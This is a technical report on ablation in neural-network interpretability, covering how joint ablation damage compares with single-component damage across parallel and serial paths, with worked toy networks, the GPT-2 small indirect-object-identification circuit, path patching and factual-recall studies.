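# Additive and non-additive effects of ablating parallel and serial paths in neural networks

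## What ablating a path measures and when effects add

Ablation is the practice of disabling part of a trained neural network and measuring how much worse the network then performs a task. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. If performance collapses when a part is disabled, the behaviour depended on that part. When two parts are ablated together, the damage may equal, fall short of, or exceed the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The outcome depends largely on how the parts are wired: they may feed the output in parallel, one may act through the other, or each may be able to compensate for the loss of the other.

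### Components and paths

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable next tokens. Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head compares a query vector from the current position in the text with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and copies information from the positions that match strongly. The MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

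Heads and MLPs pass results to one another only through a shared channel called the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream is the running sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Each component reads from this sum and adds its output to it. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add.

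This layout gives information many routes from input to output. A path is one such route, through a particular sequence of components. A toy two-layer transformer with head A in the first layer, head B in the second, and no MLPs has four paths: straight down the residual stream past both heads, through A alone, through B alone, and through A and then B. Elhage and colleagues list the paths by writing the model as a product with one factor per layer and expanding it into a sum with one term per path. The sum treats the attention patterns as fixed. Head A can also change where B attends by altering B's queries or keys, and that influence also counts as a path through A and B.

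Two components are parallel if no path runs through both, and serial if at least one path runs through the first and then the second. A and B in the toy model are serial, but each also has a path to the output that avoids the other, so in a transformer some of what A contributes can bypass B. Heads in the same layer are always parallel. Whether heads in different layers are serial in practice depends on the weights. Any later head could in principle read what any earlier head wrote, but each head reads and writes only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so a later head can easily read little of what an earlier one wrote. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads had no substantial connection of this kind.

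### Removing a component and scoring the result

Measuring the damage from an ablation requires a behaviour and a score for it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper's main score is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means that the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name, cancels out in the subtraction.

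Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the input. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a fixed offset, and they found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays constant, so the choice of set matters. One name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is duplicated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names.

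The third option is the component's output on one other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some outputs with those from "The Louvre is in". The two prompts share their language and grammar, so any change in the answer comes from the change of landmark. They call this noising because it puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and tests what is enough to restore the behaviour. It usefully complements ablation, though it removes nothing. All three replacement values have been in use for years, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists projects that chose each. It also cites an argument for the third, that zeros and averages push a model too far from any state a real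 input could produce. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) found that the size of the measured damage can depend heavily on the replacement value, and the choice of score matters as well.

Ablating a component cuts every path through it. Later components then run on the altered residual stream, so the score reflects both the loss of the component and the resulting changes in later components. Path patching is narrower. It replaces a component's output only in the input to a chosen later component and leaves the other paths alone. Wang and colleagues used it to work out which attention heads feed into which others.

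### Damage and interaction

Let Y be the average logit difference, or whatever other score the experimenter has chosen. The damage from ablating a set S of components is the drop in that score:

D(S) = Y(intact model) − Y(model with S ablated)

The interaction between two components A and B is the joint damage minus the two single damages:

I(A,B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

A pair is additive if its interaction is zero, sub-additive if the interaction is negative, and super-additive if it is positive. D(A and B) − D(A) is the effect of cutting B after A has been cut, so I(A,B) is that effect minus the effect of cutting B in the intact model. If the pair is sub-additive, the second cut has a smaller effect than it would have had alone.

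*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) calls I(A,B) second-order non-additivity and computes it on the whole list of logits rather than on one score. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) calls it the cross-interaction and gives it the same sign as here. Both papers extend it to larger sets. For three components, the joint damage is the sum of three single damages, three pairwise interactions and one three-way term. The number of terms roughly doubles with each added component, reaching about 67 million for 26 heads, so researchers often treat groups of heads as single components. The formula for I(A,B) is the same when A and B are groups.

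Ablation sometimes improves a score, which makes the damage negative. A sub-additive joint effect can then be larger in size than the sum of the single effects. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), an early comparison of pairwise ablations with the sum of single ones, contains an example from a small classifier. Removing one unit raised the share of correctly classified objects in a certain class by 3.14 percentage points, removing another raised it by 0.45, and removing both raised it by 5.16. The joint gain is larger than the 3.59-point sum of the single gains, but the interaction by the formula above is −5.16 + 3.14 + 0.45 = −1.57, which is sub-additive.

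### Three toy cases

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a network into three kinds of gate, according to how a receiving component combines inputs from two or more senders. Suppose a behaviour has a logit difference of 10 and depends entirely on one receiver with two senders, A and B.

| Gate | When the behaviour survives | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | I(A,B) |
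|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | In part, as long as one sender is left: A supplies 4 units and B supplies 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 |
| AND | Only if both senders are intact | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 |
| OR | If either sender is intact | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 − 0 − 0 = +10 |

The effects of the single cuts add up to the effect of cutting both paths only in the ADDER. In the AND gate, either cut alone removes the whole behaviour, which is 10 units, so the two effects add up to 20. In the OR gate, neither cut alone has any effect, so they add up to zero, and someone who ablated one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither sender contributed to the behaviour.

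According to Heimersheim and Nanda, an AND structure can arise where a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR structure where parallel heads perform the same function. So the effects of ablating parallel heads don't always add. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating one set of heads together with its backups did 1.9 times the total damage of the individual ablations.

Chen and colleagues also tested their gates on a real model, GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They removed either one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing one connection had about as much effect as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two had clearly more effect than removing one, and for OR gates, removing one had little effect. The OR result follows largely from how they labelled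 the connections, because they counted a connection as OR if denoising found it and noising missed it, which nearly amounts to saying that removing it alone has little effect. The comparison of one removal with two in the AND and ADDER gates is better evidence, since the labels did not determine its result in advance.

Real components seldom match a gate exactly, so the gates are best treated as the extremes of a range. For example, if B can make up for most but not all of what A supplies, the effect might be 3 units from cutting A, 0 from cutting B and 10 from cutting both, for an interaction of +7.

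The word "superposition" can be confusing here because it has several meanings. In physics, the superposition principle states that a linear system responds to several stimuli at once with the sum of its separate responses, so superposition means that effects add. In interpretability, it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues use it this way for the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons that communicate through it. When used loosely about ablations, it can also mean that effects overlap, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This report uses "sub-additive" for that last case, since it is nearly the opposite of the physics meaning.

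### The IOI circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, for the IOI task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this circuit the closest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour. They attribute its credibility to the manual work behind it, which included ablating whole groups of heads.

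The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Nine heads from three classes detect the repeated name. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and output its position. Induction heads reach a similar result in two steps. A previous-token head first copies information about "John" onto the token that follows the first "John". An induction head at the second "John" then attends to that token because the copied information matches the current name, and its output also points to the first "John".

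Four S-Inhibition heads pick up this information at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. They write into the queries of the three name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output, and steer their attention away from "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name. Numbered by layer and then head, both from zero, the S-Inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and the name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. To test the link between the first stage and the second, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they did the same to the S-Inhibition heads.

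Two more classes of heads act near the output. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong. The eight backup name movers normally do little to move the name but take over when the regular name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues discovered them when they ablated all three name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

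The circuit contains both serial and parallel paths. A previous-token head, an induction head, an S-Inhibition head and a name mover form a serial chain. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 share a layer and are parallel. The negative name movers are in the same layer as the final name mover or in a later layer, so they can respond to the output of the layer 9 heads.

The 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is ablated. The circuit matches the full model less well when more heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the two differently, and found some that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. They did not ablate the MLPs in any of these tests. The list of heads is a good guide to how the intact model does the task, but it is less reliable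 for predicting what the model does once several of its parts are removed.

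## Why separate paths add and shared paths overlap in a linear network

Ablation effects are easiest to predict in a linear network, where each component's response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to the individual inputs. The network's output is then a sum with one term per path, and an ablation deletes some of those terms. If two ablations delete different terms, their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. If they delete some of the same terms, that sum counts the shared terms twice, while the joint effect counts them once. A large part of a transformer becomes linear when an experimenter fixes a few of its internal quantities, so the linear case is a useful baseline for measurements on trained models.

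### Expanding a network into paths

Take a network of two blocks, each of which multiplies the stream by a weight and adds the result back in. A stream that starts at x becomes (1 + w1)x after the first block and (1 + w2)(1 + w1)x after the second. Multiplying out gives

(1 + w1)(1 + w2)x = x + w1x + w2x + w1w2x

The four terms are the paths past both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. The same algebra works when the weights are matrices and a layer has several attention heads. A layer with heads h1 and h2 contributes the factor (1 + h1 + h2). Because both heads are in the same factor, no term of the expansion contains both.

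An attention head is not linear because, although it copies information linearly, a nonlinear operation determines where it copies from. Elhage and colleagues separate the two operations by running the model twice. They record every head's attention pattern in the first run, then fix the patterns to those recorded values in the second, which makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

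Layer normalization rescales the stream before each component by dividing it by a number that depends on the stream, so that number also has to be held constant. Gong and colleagues recorded these numbers in GPT-2 small and replayed them in later runs. Replaying them in the intact model reproduced its logits to within 0.001. MLPs are harder to make linear because their neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. Elhage and colleagues found no equivalent method for MLPs and worked mainly with models that don't have them.

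The expansion also depends on how a model arranges each layer. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the residual stream after the heads in its layer have written to it, so a head and the MLP in the same layer are serial. The GPT-NeoX family, which includes the Pythia models, computes the heads and the MLP from the same input, as Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*. In these models, a head and the MLP in the same layer are therefore parallel.

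### The shared-path rule

The logit difference is a convenient score because it is linear in the logits, so the score is the sum of the paths' contributions. Setting a component to zero removes every path through it and leaves the others unchanged. D(S) is therefore the total contribution of all paths that pass through at least one member of S.

For two components A and B, let a be the summed contribution of the paths through A but not B, b that of the paths through B but not A, and s that of the paths through both. Then

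D(A) = a + s

D(B) = b + s

D(A and B) = a + b + s

I(A,B) = (a + b + s) − (a + s) − (b + s) = −s

The interaction is the negative of the shared paths' total contribution. Parallel components have no shared paths, so their effects add exactly. The effects of serial components are sub-additive when the shared paths help the answer on balance and super-additive when they hurt it. These effects can also be additive, because the later component's output doesn't depend on the earlier one's or because helpful and harmful shared paths cancel.

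The table applies the rule to small networks with an input of 1. A is the first block and B the second.

| Network | Intact output | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, 1 + w1 + w2, both weights 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Serial, (1 + w1)(1 + w2), both weights 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Serial with no way around, w1w2, both weights 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Serial, (1 + w1)(1 + w2), with w1 = 1 and w2 = −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |

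In the second row, cutting either block reduces the output from 4 units to 2, and cutting both reduces it to 1. The individual losses add up to 4, but the joint loss is only 3 because both individual losses include the 1 unit carried by the path through both blocks. The third row has the same pattern as the AND gate because the whole output runs through both blocks.

In the last row, the second block works against the first. Cutting the second block alone raises the output from 1 to 2, and the shared path contributes −0.5, so the interaction is positive. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small may play this role. The rule predicts a negative interaction for helpful chains, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured one in some but not all pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small.

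### Three or more components

With three components, some paths run through all three, and adding up the pairwise terms subtracts those paths too often. Inclusion and exclusion, the counting rule for overlapping sets, corrects for this:

D(A, B and C) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + t

Here t is the summed contribution of the paths that pass through all three blocks, and it enters with a plus sign. For example, three blocks of weight 1 give an output of 8. Cutting any one block lowers the output by 4 and cutting any two lowers it by 6, so each pairwise interaction is 6 − 8 = −2. Cutting all three lowers it by 7, which is the sum of the three single effects (12), the three pairwise interactions (−6) and t (1).

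A helpful path through several components contributes negatively to the interaction term among an even number of those components and positively to the term among an odd number. A positive three-way term is therefore not evidence of redundancy by itself, because a chain of helpful components produces one.

Elhage and colleagues measure all paths of a given length together. They record the attention patterns, then run the model with those patterns fixed and every head's contribution to the stream set to zero, which leaves only the direct path. They save what each head would have written during that run and insert those outputs in the next run, which adds the paths through exactly one head. Each further run allows one more head per path. The differences in loss (the model's prediction error) between successive runs measure how much the paths of each length contribute.

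In the two-layer model, paths through two heads in succession made little difference. But the method holds attention patterns fixed, so it measures only information that one head copies and another copies again. It misses any effect the earlier head has on where the later head attends, which is how a previous-token head contributes to an induction head.

### Replacement values other than zero

An ablation that replaces an output with an average, or with an output from another prompt, changes the signal along a path but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the two-block network, suppose A writes a to the stream, so B writes b = w2(x + a). The experimenter replaces a with a′ and b with b′. Replacing a removes Δ = a − a′ from A's output.

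D(A) = Δ + w2Δ

D(B) = b − b′

D(A and B) = Δ + b − b′

I(A,B) = −w2Δ

Replacing a with a′ causes damage of Δ directly and another w2Δ through B, which responds to the change. If B's output is also fixed at b′, it can't respond, so the joint damage doesn't include the second loss. The interaction is therefore −w2Δ. With both weights and the input at 1, a′ = 0.4 and b′ = 1.5, the damage is 1.2 from ablating A, 0.5 from ablating B and 1.1 from ablating both, which gives an interaction of −0.6. The choice of b′ doesn't affect the interaction, provided b′ is the same whether or not A is ablated.

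If a′ comes from another prompt and A writes the same thing on both prompts, Δ is zero. Ablating A then shows no damage and no interaction, even if A supplies most of what B reads.

### Cutting a node, an edge or a whole path

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish three targets for an ablation. A node cut replaces a component's output for every later component that receives it. An edge cut replaces the output for only one chosen later component. A branch cut removes one path from input to output. For the branch cut, the experimenter redraws the network as a "treeified" graph, in which every component appears once for each path that uses it. Each path then has its own copy of the input, so changing that copy affects no other path.

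The difference is visible in the network of three blocks with weight 1 and output 8.

| Cut | Paths lost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Node: block 2 | through 2; 1 and 2; 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Edge: from block 1 to block 2 | through 1 and 2; 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Whole path: through blocks 1 and 2 only | through 1 and 2 | 1 |

The same rule applies to edges as to nodes. Cutting either the edge from block 1 to block 2 or the edge from block 2 to block 3 lowers the output by 2, but cutting both lowers it by only 3, because the path through all three blocks uses both edges. The effects of cutting whole paths always add in a linear network, even when the paths share components. The path through block 1 alone and the path through blocks 1 and 2 both use block 1, but each path is a separate term of the sum, so cutting either one lowers the output by 1 and cutting both lowers it by 2.

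The drawback is the number of paths. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can use one of 12 heads or none, and either use or skip the MLP. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left branch cuts out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

Freezing the later component isolates shared paths with less computation. In the two-block network with output 4, block 2 writes 2 units. Ablating block 1 lowers the output to 2, but only to 3 if block 2 is held at those 2 units. The 1-unit difference is the shared path's contribution. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) froze four later heads together because cutting one edge at a time leaves the other heads receiving the signal. In the most dust-attenuated fifth of the data, freezing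 them removed only about 3% of the effect of ablating the earlier head.

### Path patching and Isolating Path Effects

Path patching, as Wang and colleagues first used it, changes what one head sends to chosen receivers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layer functions f0 and f1, each with a skip connection around it. Giving every path its own copy of the input turns the network into

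f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

When all four places receive the same prompt, this is the original network. To test a hypothesis about which paths matter, the experimenter feeds the original prompt to those paths and a different prompt to the rest. If the output barely changes, the chosen paths are enough to produce the behaviour on those prompts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested accounts of induction heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. In the simplest account, the key input comes through a previous-token head, while the query and value inputs come straight from the tokens. The paths in this account scored 28.2%, where 100% means the same loss as the original model on every token and 0% means doing no better than if the induction heads did not matter. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, a window of three recent tokens, and one head's copying of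 words that tend to recur raised the score to 73.5%. The simple account was right about the main connections but left out most of the paths that the heads depend on.

Using the same replacement prompt for all the unimportant paths can make the damage from different paths cancel. Suppose f0 roughly outputs −x, so that the path through it cancels the skip connection around it. Replacing either path alone has a large effect, but replacing both has almost none. In the linear case, the two separate effects are equal and opposite, so they sum to the joint effect of zero and the pair is additive.

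Isolating Path Effects (*IPE*; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) is designed to score one complete path at a time. It treats the loss of the first component's output as a change in the next component's input. It then computes the next component with and without this change and passes only the difference along the path. At the end, it adds the last difference to the final residual stream. An ordinary edge cut instead lets the receiving component's new output spread to everything downstream, so the score mixes several paths.

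In a linear network, this procedure returns exactly the path's term in the expansion. In a real, nonlinear network, each difference also depends on the other signals entering the component, which the procedure holds at their normal values. The scores of separate paths therefore may not add up to the effect of removing them together.

The method recovered 97.5% of the components in the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small but only 47.6% of its connections. On a public circuit-finding benchmark, the version that substitutes a different prompt scored 2.24 for circuit performance on the same model and task, close to the 2.30 of ordinary edge patching. The version that removes each path scored 0.72, against 0.25 for a random choice. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, the two versions scored 0.35 and 0.42 on the IOI task, little better than the random score of 0.28 and well below edge patching at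 1.21.

Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few paths in the larger model. The search works backwards from the output and extends a partial path only if its score exceeds a threshold, and the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The search can also miss strong paths. In a linear network, the score of a partial path is the sum of the effects of all complete paths that end with it, so two strong paths with opposite effects can cancel, and the search would then discard both.

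### Lesion experiments on image networks

The many-paths view goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from a trained 54-block residual network and single layers from a trained 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections. Both networks classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the residual network had no noticeable effect, except for the few blocks that shrink the image.

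"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" explains the contrast between the VGG and residual networks by counting paths. The VGG network has one path, so any deletion breaks it. The residual network has 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. Deleting 10 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original (the paper gives a millionth, apparently a slip), and raised the error rate from about 6% to around 20%. Deleting 20 blocks caused a severe drop in accuracy. The error also rose smoothly as more blocks were shuffled.

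Path counts alone cannot explain this, because a network that depended equally on all its paths would perform much worse after losing half of them. Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the training signal came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up 0.45% of the total. When they retrained the network using a random subset of 23 blocks at a time, so that it used only short paths, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training. Deleting blocks removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. By their formula, removing 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about 34% of the five-block paths but only 1.5% of the 17-block paths.

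Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another, but weak blocks would explain much of the same evidence. If both weights in the two-block network are 0.1, the output is 1.21. Cutting either block lowers it by 0.11 and cutting both lowers it by 0.21, so the interaction is only −0.01. Veit and colleagues also did not compare joint damage with the sum of single damages. The effects on error rate may well have been super-additive, because most single deletions had no noticeable effect and ten together raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points. An error rate changes only when the top answer does, so small losses can go undetected until they accumulate.

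*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cites work by Gromov and colleagues that removed up to half of the layers in language models with little loss in prediction quality. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Layers in the second half mattered for the next-token prediction but had little effect on the computations of later layers. By the shared-path rule, such layers should interact weakly when ablated together, even though they are in series.

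### When paths change one another's values

Paths can share parameters and still add, as the two terms containing w1 do in the first expansion above. *On residual network depth* (2025) objects that the paths of a residual network share parameters and so are not independent, unlike the members of a true ensemble. But additivity fails because of nonlinear components, which can let one path change the value of another.

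In a nonlinear network, the first step to fail is writing the output as a sum over paths. In the two-function example, f1 receives f0(x3) + x2, and if f1 is nonlinear, its output does not split into one part from f0(x3) and another from x2. An experimenter can still treeify the graph and change one path's input, but the path no longer has a fixed contribution of its own.

Parallel components can interact when they feed into a nonlinear neuron. Suppose A and B each send 1 unit to a neuron that outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. The neuron outputs 1, and cutting A, B or both reduces that to 0, so the interaction is −1. This neuron acts as an AND gate. If the neuron instead outputs its input capped at 1, cutting either component leaves the output at 1 and cutting both reduces it to 0, so the interaction is +1. This neuron acts as an OR gate. In both cases, no path runs through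 both A and B.

The second assumption that fails is that a cut leaves the remaining paths unchanged. Attention patterns depend on the residual stream, so cutting one component can change where a later head attends. If attention patterns were frozen, ablating the S-Inhibition heads of the IOI circuit would leave the name movers attending to "Mary" as before, and the expansion would miss most of the ablation's effect. An attention score is also the product of a query and a key. If A supplies all of the query and B all of the key, cutting either one removes the match, so the interaction is negative even though A and B may be parallel.

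Normalization has a similar effect, since a cut changes the size of the stream and so rescales everything later read from it. This doesn't seem to explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization scale, their method ranked the known backups above other heads more accurately, scoring 0.983 instead of 0.941, where 1 is perfect.

The path-patching results on induction heads give some idea of how far whole-path cuts can depart from additivity. Restricting only the value input to the paths in the simple account left 35.9% of the effect unexplained, restricting only the query left 51.3%, and restricting only the key left 46.7%. These sum to 133.9%, but restricting all three together left 71.8% unexplained. Part of the gap probably comes from multiplying queries by keys. Part may come from the score, which averages absolute changes in loss, so changes in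 opposite directions cannot cancel when the cuts are made separately.

Two ablations can interact even in a linear network, so a non-zero interaction does not by itself show nonlinearity. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares two ways of predicting the effect of ablating both a head and the MLP after it. The first holds the MLP's output at its original value when the head is cut, which makes the two effects add by construction. The second recomputes the MLP's output from the altered stream. Because the first method ignores even the linear shared path from the head through the MLP, the difference between the two predictions combines the effect of that path with any curvature. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured non-negligible interactions between heads and MLPs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and these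 also do not by themselves show nonlinearity.

Oskin's measurements suggest that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what the layer received. He attributes that share mostly to moving and organizing information rather than choosing the next token, so the remaining quarter could still determine the answer. The size of the shared-path rule's error for a given pair depends on curvature, meaning how much a component's response to one signal changes when another signal is missing.

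## Parallel paths whose contributions add in trained models

In a trained model, the contributions of parallel paths to the logits during an ordinary run always sum to the model's output. The damage from ablating these paths may add only roughly, because an ablation can change what later components do. There is good evidence that models reach answers by combining separate contributions, but much less evidence on how closely the damages add.

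### Three paths in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, an MLP and about 2.9 million parameters. The model has no normalization, so each logit is the exact sum of a term directly from the current token and its position, a term from the attention heads and a term from the MLP.

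The model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". But "E" is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three paths, and it has the highest total score.

| Path | "E" | "Mrs" | "ely" | "ATION" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
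| Attention | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| MLP | 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Summing works here because the paths raise the logits of different wrong tokens but all raise the logit of the right one. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, and a low score on any one path makes a token less probable. In the example, "E" is about 55 times as probable as "ATION" after summing.

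Because the contributions add, the model can also work despite some bad connections. The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Turner and colleagues think such weights are a by-product of fitting many connections into a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. This one does little harm because the other paths outweigh it. Its estimated effect on the output is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

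The effect of an ablation depends on where it is made. Cutting only the three connections into the logits removes only the three terms, so the effects on a logit difference add exactly. Ablating the attention heads also changes the MLP's input. As with the serial blocks of a linear network, the effects of ablating attention and the MLP add only if the MLP contributes the same amount with and without attention, which it often won't. Turner and colleagues approximated the MLP with 4,096 simpler units, one of which responds to line breaks in blocks of code. The current token determines how much input this unit needs from attention to switch on, and the attention heads supply that input when the context looks like code. Ablating attention should therefore switch the unit off and remove its contribution too.

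### Factual recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a similar pattern in how language models recall facts. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their dataset had 106 prompts covering ten relations, including countries, sports and capital cities. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens.

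They count a model as additive on a task if it meets three conditions. Several components must each raise the logit of the right answer directly and independently. These components must favour different sets of tokens, which rules out a model that adds two copies of the same thing. Their outputs must also reinforce one another on the right answer, even if no component alone would rank it first.

To test this, Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The product is the amount the component adds to each token's logit. Because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, they also split each head's contribution into the part from the subject ("The Colosseum") and the part from the relation ("is in the country of").

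A head counted as a subject head if, on average, more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer came from the subject tokens as from the relation tokens. A head counted as a relation head if the reverse was true, and the heads in between were mixed. The MLPs at the last position were the fourth mechanism.

| Mechanism | What it raises on the Colosseum prompt | Share of the right answer's logit, all prompts |
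|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | Countries in general | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with extra weight on Italy | 27% |
| MLPs | Countries in general | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lowered the correct answer's logit, so they are fractions of the helpful contributions rather than of the whole logit.

The subject heads respond to the subject almost regardless of the question. For example, one of them still raises the logit for "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. The relation heads respond mostly to the question. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, average performance on the sports question did not fall, so those outputs carried little information about the athlete.

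Contributions can even add within a single head. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation tokens lead one mixed head to add 1.08 to the logit of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball". The subject tokens add another 0.40 to "basketball", so the head's total is higher for "basketball" (1.43) than for "games" (1.35).

A logit difference between two countries would hide much of this, because relation heads and MLPs raise the logits of "Italy" and "Spain" by similar amounts. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the IOI circuit likewise leaves out how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next.

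They also measured damage by the model's loss on the right answer. Because other components can compensate for an ablated one, they cut only the direct connection from each mechanism to the logits. Every cut raised the loss on all eight relations they report. Four of the eight show how much the balance between mechanisms varies.

| Relation | Intact loss | Subject heads cut | Relation heads cut | Mixed heads cut | MLPs cut |
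|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

These results strongly support the claim that all four mechanisms matter, but they don't show whether the effects of cutting them are additive. For the country prompts, the four increases in loss sum to about 7.9. Chughtai and colleagues cut only one mechanism at a time, so they had no joint cut to compare with that sum.

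### Adding contributions and adding damages

In any transformer, once the final normalization scale is fixed, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so contributions within one run add up however the components are wired. This additivity therefore doesn't distinguish parallel paths from a serial chain. Chughtai and colleagues discovered where the contributions come from and how they differ.

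Damage is the difference in output between the intact run and the ablated run, and later components may behave differently in the ablated run. Suppose heads A and B each contribute 4 units to the logit difference, and neither reads from the other. A later head contributes nothing in the intact model, 1 unit if only one of A and B is ablated, and 4 units if both are.

| Cut | Lost directly | Added by the later head | Damage |
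|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 8 | 4 | 4 |

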